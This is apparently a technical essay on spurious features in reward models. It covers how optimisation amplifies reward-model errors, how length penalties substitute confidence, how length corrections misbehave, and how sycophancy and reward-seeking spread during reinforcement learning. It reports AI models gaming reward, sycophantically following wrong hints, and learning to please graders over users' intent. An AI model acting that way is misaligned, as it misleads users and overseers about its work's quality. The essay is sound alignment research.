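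Training a policy against a reward model changes which responses the reward model has to score. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses contains a flattering phrase, and the reward model wrongly gives the phrase 2 extra points. If the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing by $e^{2/\beta}$. The phrase then appears in about 5% of responses at $\beta = 0.5$ and 75% at $\beta = 0.25$. A test set of 1,000 ordinary responses would contain the phrase about once, so the error would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy on that set.

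Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warned in *Loose lips sink ships* that a reward model can score almost perfectly on held-out data and still mislead the policy. They train a large reward model together with a small one that receives text with random noise added. The small model is supposed to absorb the length bias, and the developer discards the small model before training the policy. Nothing restricts the small model to length, so it could also absorb other easy cues, including legitimate ones.

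Substitution needs only two features. Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with variance 1, the reward model gives each a weight of 0.4, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then shifts average confidence by 0.4, plus 0.4 times the correlation between the two features. Removing length from the reward leaves a shift of 0.4.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Length shift, before / after removal | Confidence shift, before / after removal |
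|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2 / −0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 |

A negative correlation is plausible because hedging adds words. In that case, rewarding length also encourages hedging, which limits the rise in confidence. Removing the length reward then doubles the rise, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed.

All three rows use the same reward model and edit and differ only in the reference policy, so their scores on a fixed audit set are identical. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a similar construction, in which one edit is a success, a success with side effects, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on which of four reference policies is used.

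The theorem does not rule out audits that use the reference policy's own responses. A developer could use those responses to measure the correlation in the table directly. They could also predict the trained policy's average confidence by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalising the weights separately for each prompt. The prediction becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from its starting point, because the responses with the largest weights are then too rare in the sample.

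### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting.

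| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the damage.

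The run shows that the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy, but not that one change caused the other. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so some of the drop may come from penalising length too heavily.

A separate analysis of length and sycophancy used 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs, even though this correlation suggests that a length penalty might increase it. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that suppressing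 one will noticeably change the other.

### Corrections that pass the audit

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a reward model without retraining it, by estimating the average reward of responses of similar length and subtracting it from each response's reward. The paper reports an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and better length-controlled win rates for policies trained on the corrected rewards.

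Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five other reward-model set-ups, using each reward model to pick the best of several responses. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four state-of-the-art reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and the correlation grew in the four state-of-the-art models.

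The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

Pooling answers from different prompts can mislead. For example, one prompt might have answers of 100 and 200 words, each with a reward of 1, and another might have answers of 300 and 400 words, each with a reward of 3. Within each prompt, reward doesn't vary with length, and the difference between prompts doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation but makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.8 lower than the shorter one.

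Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting their own re-tests. Another twelve reported better quality from the trained policy or selected responses but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality. So none of the 30 could rule out substitution, although some of the methods may well have worked.

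Their remedy is to test the responses that result from optimisation:

1. Use the original and the corrected reward model to train a policy briefly, or to select the best of many responses.
2. Compare the true quality of the two sets of responses, along with their length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report whether the correction changed the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.
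4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

They prove that such measurements are sufficient to classify the outcome, but this is nearly true by definition, because they define the outcomes by changes in true quality and in the other spurious features. Any change in another spurious feature counts as redirection, even a welcome one. For example, in the last row of the confidence table, removing the length reward also reduces overconfidence, which would still be classified as a side effect.

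Measuring true quality is the hard part because most requests to an assistant, unlike trivia questions, don't have answer keys. The guarantee also covers only the features the developer measures, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, so a policy could still exploit a feature nobody thought to measure.

### Cues that hold in every environment

Invariance methods find a spurious feature only if its link to the label changes between environments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Running right worked in every training level, so comparing those levels could not have revealed the mistake.

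The equivalent in preference training is learning what pleases the grader. Suppose the correct answer wins 90% of comparisons in one data source and 70% in another, where annotators check less carefully, while the answer annotators find most convincing wins 95% in both. If a model can predict what each group will find convincing, the invariance test will accept that cue and reject correctness, because the correct answer's win rate differs between the sources.

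Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such a cue spreads during reinforcement learning. Let $s$ measure a trait of a response, such as sycophancy, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait score of each response is fixed, the change in the average trait is

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

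This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If half of all responses are sycophantic, and an update makes each sycophantic response 10% more probable and each of the others 10% less probable, the covariance is 0.05 and sycophancy rises from 50% to 55%. The equation gives the same result whether sycophancy caused the reward or merely accompanied something that did.

In their experiment, a model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on correctness. When hints were right at least 50% of the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test, and the equation closely matched how this tendency grew. Guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time, so a model weak at arithmetic earned more reward by following the hint. Comparing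 sources with different hint accuracies could reveal this tendency.

More varied training data would normally reduce reliance on local cues of this kind, but it may favour more general cues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had earlier proposed the same hypothesis based on a toy model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

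Suppose each update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. Suppose also that a habit that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, and a general strategy of pleasing the grader starts at 0.0001.

| 1,000 updates spread over | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 210 | 2.1 |
| 100 environments | 0.011 | 2.1 |

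With 100 environments, each local habit gets only ten updates, while every update reinforces the general strategy. Doing the task properly is also a general strategy, so which of the two the model learns depends on how common each is at the start and how reliably each earns reward, not on variety alone.

The framework concerns reinforcement learning, so it applies to a policy trained against a reward model. It is relevant to preference models because adding environments can expose cues that work in only some of them, while leaving untouched a cue that works in all of them. It doesn't show that a reward model fitted to comparisons becomes a reward-seeker, since that model only predicts choices and receives no reward. It also doesn't show that varied comparisons make a reward model or a DPO policy less reliable.

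Evidence of reward-seeking in trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

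Their test separates two goals that coincide in training. Applying it to a preference model would require comparisons in which the more convincing answer is worse, labeled by someone who can tell which answer is better.
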